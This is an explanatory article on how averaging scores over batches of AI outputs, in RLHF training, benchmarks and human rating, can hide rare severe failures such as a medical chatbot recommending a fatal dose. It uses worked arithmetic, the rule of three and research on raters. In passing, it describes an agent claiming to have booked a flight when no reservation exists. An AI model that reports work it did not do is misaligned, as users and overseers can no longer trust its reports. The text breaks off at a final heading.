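# How averaging over batches of AI outputs hides rare severe failures

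## What does it mean to judge a batch of outputs?

Judging a batch of AI outputs means forming one assessment of many responses, usually an average score or an overall verdict. Developers do this when they train a model or compare a new version with an old one, and customers rely on the results when they choose between products. The method takes little effort and is accurate for many purposes, but it works badly for a system that almost always behaves well and in rare cases does great harm. The harmful response may be missing from the batch, or hundreds of ordinary responses may outweigh it, so the system with the better average can be the more dangerous one.

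### Terms

Most of these systems are language models, programs that generate text in reply to a prompt (a question or instruction). Some work as agents, meaning they take many actions in a row to complete a task.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One response of a model to one prompt | A chatbot's answer to "Can I take these two medicines together?" |
| Episode | One complete run of an agent on a task, made of many actions | An agent searches for flights, compares fares and books a seat |
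| Batch | A set of outputs or episodes from one system that someone judges together | 500 answers from the same medical chatbot |
| Rater | A person, or a model standing in for one, who scores or compares outputs | A pharmacist who grades each answer from 1 to 5 |
| Severity | How much harm a failure does, however often it happens | Recommending a fatal dose is more severe than misspelling the drug's name |
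| Failure rate | The share of outputs or episodes that fail, on a stated set of prompts or situations | Two wrong answers to 500 customer questions, or 0.4% |
| Tail | The worst small share of a system's outcomes | The five most harmful answers of the 500, or the worst 1% |

A severe failure is an output or episode whose harm is far greater than that of an ordinary mistake. Severity and failure rate vary independently. Two chatbots can both fail on 0.4% of questions while one misspells names and the other recommends fatal doses. A failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used, since a chatbot that reliably answers questions about adult doses may often fail on questions about infant doses.

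Usage of "episode" varies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, because in the usual training set-up the answer does not determine the next prompt. For agents, it is more useful to count the whole run as one episode. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and separates its transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of the world afterwards). A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a rater who reads only that closing message will miss the failure.

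Raters are often models themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). This is sound advice for judging ordinary quality, but a representative sample from a mostly reliable system contains few or no severe failures, so good agreement on it is weak evidence that the grader would recognise one.

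### Where the scores come from

Both training and testing use batches of scored outputs. The best-known training method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already follow instructions and proceeds in three steps.

1. Developers collect comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Many interfaces let the rater say by how much, on a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used eight such levels, Lambert reports, and still reduced them to a plain choice between A and B before training.

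2. They fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The standard version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards, r_A and r_B:

   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A rater is equally likely to choose either of two outputs with equal rewards, and has about an 88% chance of choosing an output whose reward is higher by 2. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

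3. They train the original model to raise its expected reward. The model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, the goal is to maximise

   E[r(x, y)] − β · D

   where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over prompts and possible answers, D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

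Lambert instead counts the earlier training in following instructions as step one and combines the comparisons and the reward model into one step. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the method, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the final step. RLHF is now one part of a longer process in which developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Leading models go through many rounds of both.

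Comparisons are easy for raters to give, but *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2024) points out that comparisons and rankings omit how strongly a rater prefers one output to another. Numerical scores include this information, but people find them harder to give.

Testing relies mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the responses. The score is usually the share of responses that are correct, so a system that answers 412 of 500 questions correctly scores 82.4%. When responses are graded on a scale rather than as right or wrong, the score is normally the mean grade.

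### Three practices that look alike

The phrase "we evaluated a batch" can describe three arrangements, and each one discards different information.

In a whole-batch verdict, a rater reads, say, fifty conversations and gives the system one grade. The rater doesn't record how good each conversation was, so the only way to find out is to read them again. If one of them contained dangerous advice, nobody can tell afterwards whether the rater missed it or decided that the other forty-nine made up for it.

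In averaged single scores, a rater grades each output separately and a computer takes the mean. The mean hides how the grades are spread. An average of 4 on a five-point scale can come from a hundred 4s, or from seventy-five 5s and twenty-five 1s. Anyone with the individual grades can see the spread, but they can't tell from the grades how harmful the worst outputs were, because a rude answer and a lethal one may both have received a 1. A rater who sees one output at a time will also miss patterns that run across many of them.

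When a report gives only an average, the decision-maker sees a single figure, even if the evaluator has careful records. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. From the average alone, these readers can't tell how many outputs were averaged, what the prompts were or how bad the worst output was.

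Equal averages can hide different patterns of failure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a publication on statistical models for benchmarks, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. One task was solving word problems about small tables of data, and the other was judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models tended to be consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, performance varied less from question to question, but the models were less consistent when given the same question again. This difference might matter a lot to a buyer, since it is easier to plan around a system that reliably fails on known questions than around one that fails unpredictably. The statisticians needed the results for each question to find this difference,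 because it doesn't show in the two averages.

One evaluation can combine all of these losses, for example when a model gives each batch one grade, a script averages the grades, and a manager reads the average. Each loss needs a different fix. Publishing the worst scores would help the manager, but it wouldn't fix the loss from grading a whole batch at once, because the individual outputs have no scores to publish.

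### The levels at which averaging happens

Averaging can take place inside a single episode. If an agent takes forty actions, and one deletes a customer's records while the rest are harmless, it has behaved well on 97.5% of its steps. Classical reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of the steps in an episode, often giving later steps less weight, so small rewards on many steps can offset a modest penalty for one harmful step. Something similar can happen when several graders check different aspects of the same episode. Anthropic describes combining their results either by requiring a weighted score to reach a threshold or by requiring every grader to pass the agent. A courteous tone can compensate for a failed safety check under the weighted score, but not when every grader must pass the agent.

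A model also gives different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and evaluators often average over these repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this to make scores more precise. It calculates that, on a benchmark with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the final score by a third. More samples can cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test. But averaging also gives a prompt that draws a dangerous answer once in twenty attempts a score of 95%. Evaluators who care about consistency can instead report the chance that several attempts all succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

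The most familiar level is the average over prompts, which benchmarks report as a score. If a medical chatbot handles 990 everyday questions well and fails all ten questions about overdoses, it scores 99%. If a hundred of the thousand questions had been about overdoses, the same chatbot would have scored 90%. NIST therefore distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which can differ meaningfully.

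Averaging over steps, repeated samples and prompts hides rare severe failures. Averaging over raters raises a different problem, which is whose judgement should count when people disagree about the same output. Lambert gives the example that models trained with RLHF tend to write long answers because the average rater likes them, although some users prefer short ones. In that case, averaging overrides the preferences of a minority. Raters who saw and understood an answer giving a fatal dosage would mostly agree that it was terrible, but too few of them see it or the average gives it too little weight. Mathematicians who study voting have shown that no method of combining preferences meets every reasonable standard of fairness at once. Those theorems concern disagreement between raters, and resolving that disagreement would still leave rare failures hidden.

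### Reasons for judging batches

Given these losses, one might ask why evaluators do not simply look at outputs one by one. The main reason is noise. A single output is poor evidence about a system, since a good system sometimes answers badly and a bad one sometimes answers well. For right-or-wrong scores on independent questions, Miller gives the standard error of a benchmark score (the typical size of its chance error) as

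√(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n is the number of questions. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.4 points with 10,000. The gain is smaller when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one from the simple formula.

Even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a two-point gap between models is often small enough to be due to chance, according to the paper introducing *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results. The paper's re-analysis of one public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Ranking similar systems therefore requires many outputs, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells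 evaluators to weigh the number of questions and repeats against their budget.

The same logic applies to comparisons between groups of outputs. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) observes that when one system's outputs are better on average, a group of them becomes more likely to outscore an equal-sized group from the other system as the groups grow, at least approximately, and the probability approaches certainty. Suppose the two systems' scores follow bell curves of equal width and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparing one output from each favours the system with the higher average 56% of the time, and comparing a hundred from each favours it 92% of the time. If that system is also the one with rare catastrophic failures, larger groups make the rater more confident in the wrong choice.

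Wang and colleagues use groups of outputs to train models, but their results limit the argument that groups help with noise. Comparing groups had no advantage over comparing single outputs when a capable model labelled the groups directly, which the researchers treated as a noise-free setting.

Their other argument for judging outputs in groups, which holds even without noise, is that some properties do not exist in any single output. A picture of a man is a good response to a request for a picture of a software engineer, and only a run of such pictures reveals a bias. The researchers measured this bias on an index that is 0 when every picture shows the same gender and 0.5 when the split is even. Pictures of various occupations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.11, which corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6. Similarly, 7 is a valid answer to a request for a random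 number, but the language model Llama 3 strongly favoured it, which shows a lack of variety across its answers.

The harm in a severe failure lies in one output, and a competent reader can recognise it there without seeing any others. Measuring the failure rate does require a batch, and for a failure that occurs once in several thousand outputs, that batch has to be far larger than any person would read through to judge it.

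## How can the better average belong to the more dangerous system?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two medical chatbots, and raters score their answers from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Every answer from System A scores 7.0. System B is slightly more helpful and its answers score 7.2, except that one in 1,000 is a severe failure, such as recommending a fatal dose, and scores 0. B's average is

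0.999 × 7.2 + 0.001 × 0 = 7.193

so B wins by almost 0.2 points. The fatal advice has lowered its average by less than a hundredth of a point.

To find the score at which the failure would cost B its lead, replace the 0 with x and set B's average equal to A's:

0.999 × 7.2 + 0.001 × x = 7.0

B's average stays higher unless raters score the severe failure below about −193, and the lowest possible score is 0. For each severe failure, B gives 999 answers that are each 0.2 points better than A's, a total gain of about 200 points. A hospital that picks B for its higher average accepts one fatal recommendation in exchange for 999 slightly more helpful answers, probably without knowing it.

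### Capped scores

Averaging produces this result only because the scores are capped, which gives a fatal answer the same 0 as a useless one. If raters could give the fatal answer −1,000, B's average would drop to 6.19 and A would win easily.

A scale from 0 to 10 could in principle work if 0 stood for the fatal dose and every other answer kept its true distance from it. But rescaling the range from −1,000 to 10 in this way would put A's answers at 9.970 and B's ordinary answers at 9.972, and no rater could tell those apart. A scale fine enough to separate good answers from slightly better ones can't also show how bad a disaster is, unless the scale is very long.

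Scales built to measure severity have the same limit. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 models 10,000 factual questions and scored each error from 0.5 to 4 in half-point steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but in the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity cut the number of errors at least that bad by a factor of about 13 for Ministral and only 4.5 for DeepSeek. When people scored the errors, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different rates of decline. Model judges bunched the severe errors together, and their scores separated only 31 pairs. A simpler measure of the tail agreed only weakly with the rate of decline, so the study is better evidence that equal error rates can hide different severities than it is about which model is worse. Wang also notes that the consequences of errors can differ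 by orders of magnitude, yet the top score on this scale is only eight times the lowest score for an error.

A scale that lets very bad answers score below zero can rank systems differently from a count of their errors. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests how well four models handle Saudi dialect and culture, uses such a scale. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but did not come first, because some of its errors were severe and fell on questions worth many points. The test had only 31 prompts, and the errors were cultural rather than dangerous.

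### Missing and diluted failures

The hospital would see only batches of B's outputs, not B's true average of 7.193, and a batch can hide the failure in two more ways.

A batch of 20 answers has a 2% chance of containing the failure, so 49 raters out of 50 will never see it. If a batch does contain the fatal answer, B's average for that batch falls to 6.84, below A's, and the rater will draw the right conclusion even on the capped scale.

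A batch of 100 answers from B contains a failure 9.5% of the time. But even if a grader gives the fatal answer a 0, the 99 ordinary answers dilute it, and B's batch average is 7.128, still above A's 7.0. B's average falls below A's only if at least three failures land in the same batch, which happens about once in 6,700 batches.

With one failure in a batch of n outputs, B's average is 7.2 × (n − 1) / n, which equals the other system's 7.0 when n is 36. B therefore keeps the higher average despite one failure only if the batch has more than 36 outputs.

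| Batch size | Chance of at least one failure | B's average with one failure | Share of batches B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 6.84 | 98.0% |
| 35 | 3.4% | 6.99 | 96.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.128 | 99.98% |

Even at a batch size of 35, the most favourable to A in the table, A wins only about one batch in 29. These figures assume that ordinary scores never vary, but real scores do, so B would also lose some comparisons by chance. Larger batches would still favour B, and a batch that B lost because of a fatal answer would look like ordinary bad luck.

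Absence, dilution and capping need different remedies. If raters could give the failure −1,000, one failure would be enough for B to lose a batch of 100, despite dilution. But B would still win every batch without a failure, which is 90.5% of batches of 100 and 98% of batches of 20. A would win most batches only once they reached about 693 answers, the size at which a failure becomes more likely than not.

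### What a clean batch proves

The chance of missing a failure follows from a short formula. If each output fails with probability p, it is free of failure with probability 1 − p. If outputs are independent, the chance that all n of them are free of failure is

(1 − p)^n

The same formula also works in reverse, to find how high the failure rate could be after a clean batch. The usual convention is to take the highest rate that would still produce a clean batch 5% of the time:

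(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on a single such series.

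By the same rule, a clean batch of 100 answers from System B shows only that its failure rate is probably below 3%, which is thirty times the true rate. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same calculation for eight sets of safety test questions. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of answering all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, without a failure. A model that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. Even on the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, the model that fails once in 1,000 would have a clean result 12% of the time.

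Kaur argues against dismissing these tests altogether. Clean results are good evidence against common failures, though they are poor evidence against rare ones. AdvBench would almost certainly catch a model that fails on one prompt in 100, and 299 prompts are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

They are weaker still when the prompts resemble one another, because the formula assumes independent trials. If a test consists of families of 25 similar prompts and results within a family have a correlation of just 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones.

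In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill passes its exam if it succeeds in at least 95 of 100 episodes and no episode ends in a safety stop, for example because the robot drops an object or leaves its workspace. A skill can meet the no-stops rule by luck. The paper calculates that one with a true stop rate of 1% has a 37% chance of doing so. The researchers re-ran four skills that had come close to the pass mark, using 300 new arrangements of the objects. The four had nearly the same success rates, 96–97%, but their stop rates ranged from almost zero to 3–4%.

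Error bars don't always show how uncertain a benchmark score is. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero when every answer passes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that this implies complete certainty, however few questions the test contains. This matters in practice because specialised AI tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals that keep a sensible width at 0% and 100%.

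Prompts with no failures in a small sample can also have different underlying failure rates, which repeated sampling can reveal (*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, 2026). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to each of five models, 10,000 times per request. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had answered 74.0% harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen until about 1,000 attempts per request.

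Those percentages count requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so they are much higher than the share of answers that were harmful. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and over 10,000 attempts even occasional false alarms would raise the count. Still, the reversal suggests that a comparison based on a few answers per request can favour the model with more hidden failures.

### Multiplying by the number of users

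A failure rate that is negligible in a test can produce many failures in use, because the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of outputs. A system that fails once in a million outputs and answers a million queries a day would average one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, because some days will have none and others two or more. System B, which fails once in 1,000 outputs, would produce about 1,000 severe failures a day at the same volume.

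Popular systems are much busier than that. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. One failure per million messages that was severe would mean 2,500 severe failures a day. Use has grown since then, and in July 2026 OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

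Typical test sets are far smaller than deployment, at hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Under the rule of three, a test of 3,000 outputs with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million queries a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million outputs with no failures.

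Real queries also differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. If query i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk of a rare failure often comes from the few queries most likely to trigger it. A small test may include none of these queries, even if it draws from the same source as real use.

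Severe failures become practically certain when B is used at high volume. A hospital that asks B a hundred questions has a 90% chance of getting no fatal answers, while the company that runs B for a million users should expect them every day. Volume does not change which system has the better expected value, because B's small advantages multiply along with its failures.

### Win rates and majority verdicts

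In many evaluations, raters choose the better of two answers instead of giving numerical scores. This removes the cap but doesn't record how severe a failure is. When a rater compares one answer from each system, B wins 99.9% of the time and loses 0.1%. These figures stay the same whether the failure deserves 0, −193 or −1,000,000, because a loss by any margin counts as one loss.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses voting theory to study how much damage this does. A vote for one option over another looks the same whether the voter cares a great deal or hardly at all. The paper measures the damage as "distortion", the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method actually achieves. If users have different tastes and each makes only one comparison, every method has some distortion in the worst case. The theory concerns disagreement between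 users and limits each user's benefit to a range from 0 to 1, so it leaves out unbounded harms, but it addresses the same lack of information about intensity.

Repeated comparisons can partly reveal how much better one answer is than another. People sometimes choose the worse answer by mistake, and they do so more often when the two answers are close. If the same person made the same comparison many times, we could estimate the gap from the share of mistakes. This works for small gaps. But in the standard model of comparisons used in RLHF, a rater facing a gap of 7 units of reward picks the worse answer about once in 1,100 tries, and a rater facing a gap of 200 practically never does. Telling a bad answer from a catastrophic one this way would take thousands of repetitions of an easy choice.

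Majority voting among raters can make things worse. Suppose five raters each read a different batch of 20 answers from B and vote on whether it is better than A. Each has a 2% chance of seeing a failure and voting for A. The chance that at least three of them do so is about 1 in 13,000. If only one rater finds a fatal answer, the other four, who saw nothing wrong, will outvote that rater. Adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely, unless they share what they found.

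Some safety benchmarks also use majority votes to label individual answers. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, trained the automatic graders for its AILuminate test partly on labels from people. Three raters judged whether each answer broke the test's safety rules, and the majority decided. A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules, and the top grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% (*AILuminate*, 2025). A system that failed on one in 1,000 of the test's prompts would earn that grade, however harmful the failure was. The target was still demanding, because the prompts deliberately probe for hazards, and no system had met it when MLCommons published the test. MLCommons lists a graded measure of safety among possible improvements.

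### Doesn't expected value already count rare harms?

An economist might object that averages aren't the problem. Expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to its size. If B still has the higher expected value, the economist would say, then B is better, and worrying about the one bad answer is a mistake about probability.

The objection is right provided that the scale has no cap and the failure rate is known. If the failure scores −1,000 and occurs at a rate of one in 1,000, System A correctly has the higher expected value. Some people would still want to give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability gives them, which measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) allow, but an ordinary average is enough to reject System B.

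In practice, evaluators rarely meet either condition, and meeting the first makes the second harder to meet. A more harmful failure has to be rarer for B to be the better choice, and showing that a failure is rarer takes more outputs. If the failure scores −1,000, B is the better choice only when its failure rate is below about 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take roughly 15,000 outputs with no failures. If the failure scores −1,000,000, the rate has to be below about 1 in 5 million, which would take about 15 million.

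Kaur reaches a similar result by asking how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator considers the unsafe release 100 times worse and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, 915 prompts without a failure are enough to justify release. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator needs about 92,000.

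When the rate is unknown, someone still has to choose a number for the expected-value formula. The observed rate of zero is too optimistic, and the rule of three gives a cautious upper bound that can be far above the most reasonable estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate this with a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The observed rate was zero and the upper bound was 1.8%. They then updated the older dye's known risk, 15 in 10,000, with the new results and got an estimate of about 0.022%.

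If the same three figures applied to System B after 167 clean answers, and a severe failure scored −1,000, B's expected score would be 7.2 using the observed rate, −10.9 using the upper bound and 6.98 using the updated estimate. B would score higher than A only with the observed rate, though with the updated estimate it would fall short by just 0.02 points. Winkler and colleagues recommend the updated estimate for decisions of this kind, but it depends on a reasonable starting guess. For the dye, that guess came from long experience with a similar product. The developer of a new chatbot may have no such record of how often earlier systems gave fatal advice.

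## What do human raters notice when they see many outputs at once?

The calculations for Systems A and B assumed that a rater who reads a batch spots any fatal answer in it and scores it 0. A real rater can miss the danger, or see it but give it too little weight in the verdict on the batch. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from psychology experiments with X-ray images, gambles and shop goods. A few studies cover people who check AI outputs or label data for training AI. None of these studies tested how people give a single verdict on a large batch with one severe failure in it, so any account of what raters would do there rests largely on analogy.

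### Missing what is rare

People who are searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 with experiments on visual search. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a test in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were among 1,000 bags. If reading AI outputs works in a similar way, the extra ordinary outputs in a larger batch dilute a failure and also make a rater less likely to spot it.

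Detection can fall much further for even rarer items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. System B's fatal answers, at one in 1,000, fall in the second range. The players seemed to adjust to each item's frequency separately, so a rater might become good at catching a common fault, such as an invented reference, and still miss a rare one.

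Training and effort give limited protection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. They also list several fixes that did not remove it, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Mixing in extra targets, with feedback after each one, did improve detection, and rating procedures could do the same. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets also helped, but that frequency had a stronger influence than reward. Telling raters that severe failures matter most would probably give similarly limited help.

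One explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. This would fit the observation by Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections. Prevalence induced concept change works in the opposite direction, because people widen a category when clear examples of it become scarce. A rater might then start calling clumsy answers dangerous.

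The prevalence effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. If so, raters should notice an answer that opens with a racial slur in a batch of any size. A dose ten times too high is harder to catch because it looks much like a correct one, and spotting it takes medical knowledge and careful reading.

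### People who label data and check AI text

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), the study closest to AI training, Epping, Caplin and colleagues first re-analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because each student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous image. These seven had all judged the same image, whereas the five raters of System B each read a different batch.

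Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 users of a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the proportion was also a fifth in the practice and feedback images, individuals who answered yes or no missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine answers per image reduced this to 28%. Image classifiers trained on the combined labels reproduced most of this error, missing 24%. These raters judged photographs, not AI outputs, and cancerous cells were 200 times as common as System B's failures.

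Studies suggest that people reading AI text miss many faults, even when faults are fairly common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence (2026)* cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors, and about the same share of the omissions. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight. Most of the disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

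### Learning about a system from examples

Even a rater who overlooks nothing has to judge the system from a run of its outputs. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied this kind of judgement in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, using 100 students and six pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, and then made one choice for real money.

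The pair most like Systems A and B offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from samples.

Small samples explain much of this difference. Across the six problems, the median student drew about 15 samples, or roughly seven from each option, and seven draws from the gamble have a 48% chance of never producing the big loss. Of the 25 students who sampled this pair, 12 saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13, who saw it at least as often as expected, did the same. If the whole group had chosen like those 13, 46% would have taken the gamble, fairly close to the 36% among students who read the description. The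 groups are small, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the students' choices depended more on which outcomes they happened to see than on how they weighed them.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's argument that sampling explains the whole pattern, but maintain that people underweight rare events more than sampling alone would predict. One possible reason is that recent examples count for more. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A fatal answer near the start of a long batch may therefore affect the rater's verdict less than one near the end.

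A rater reading a batch is like the students who pressed buttons, except that System B's failure is a hundred times rarer than the big loss. A manager who reads "one answer in 1,000 recommends a fatal dose" is like the students who read descriptions. People who choose from descriptions tend to give rare outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, so the rater and the manager could reach opposite decisions about the same system.

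### Weighing a flaw that everyone can see

Even if a rater notices and remembers the fatal answer, their overall impression of the batch may still behave like an average. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2011) asked 112 students how severe a penalty for littering seemed. Students who read about a $750 fine rated it 5.83 out of 7, while those who read about a $750 fine plus two hours of community service rated that heavier penalty 5.22. Adding the mild part made the penalty seem less severe, even though each student had only two parts to combine and could see both. By analogy, a batch with one fatal answer and a dozen trivial slips might seem less bad to a rater than a batch with the fatal answer alone.

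In another of their experiments, people told to memorise the separate parts of an offer gave judgements closer to a sum, while people told to form a general impression gave judgements closer to an average. Asking raters to give a whole batch one grade likewise asks them to form a general impression.

A few bad items can also make people value a whole set less. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones.

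| What the students saw | Average offer for the smaller set | Average offer for the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| One set only | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only the larger set judged it too harshly, since a buyer can throw the broken pieces away. The same harshness would be useful in a rater of medical answers, because a fatal recommendation can't be discarded once a patient has followed it. But more than a fifth of the larger set was broken, and the questionnaire listed the broken pieces, so the students did not have to find the damage themselves.

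Hsee argues that people who judge something on its own rely on the features that are easiest to judge. Most shoppers don't know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot for the price, but they do know that broken crockery is bad. In a batch of medical answers, the easiest features to judge are probably tone and fluency, so a rater who can't tell a safe dose from a fatal one may grade the batch mainly on those.

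### When the worst moment dominates

Other research suggests that people give bad news extra weight once they have noticed it. Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2014), in *The Use of Dispreferred Markers in Word of Mouth Communication*, summarise earlier findings that negative information tends to influence people more than positive information, which is known as negativity bias. However, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found that a small amount of negative information could make people like a product more, but only if they put little effort into processing the description. A rater who is skimming, and does not grasp what a fatal dose would do to a patient, may mistake it for a minor flaw.

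According to the peak-end rule, a related finding about memory, people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for a minute and once for a minute and a half, with the water warming slightly in the last 30 seconds of the longer trial. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain but ended less badly.

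For System B, the peak-end rule gives a very different result from the arithmetic mean. If a batch has one fatal answer, scored 0, and ends with an ordinary answer, scored 7.2, the peak-end impression is 3.6 whether the batch has 20 answers or 1,000, while the mean rises from 6.84 to 7.193. A rater who judged batches this way would prefer System A after noticing a single fatal answer, however many good ones surrounded it. Reading may not work like this, since a dangerous sentence about somebody else's medicine is much less vivid than pain in one's own hand.

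### Which effect should win?

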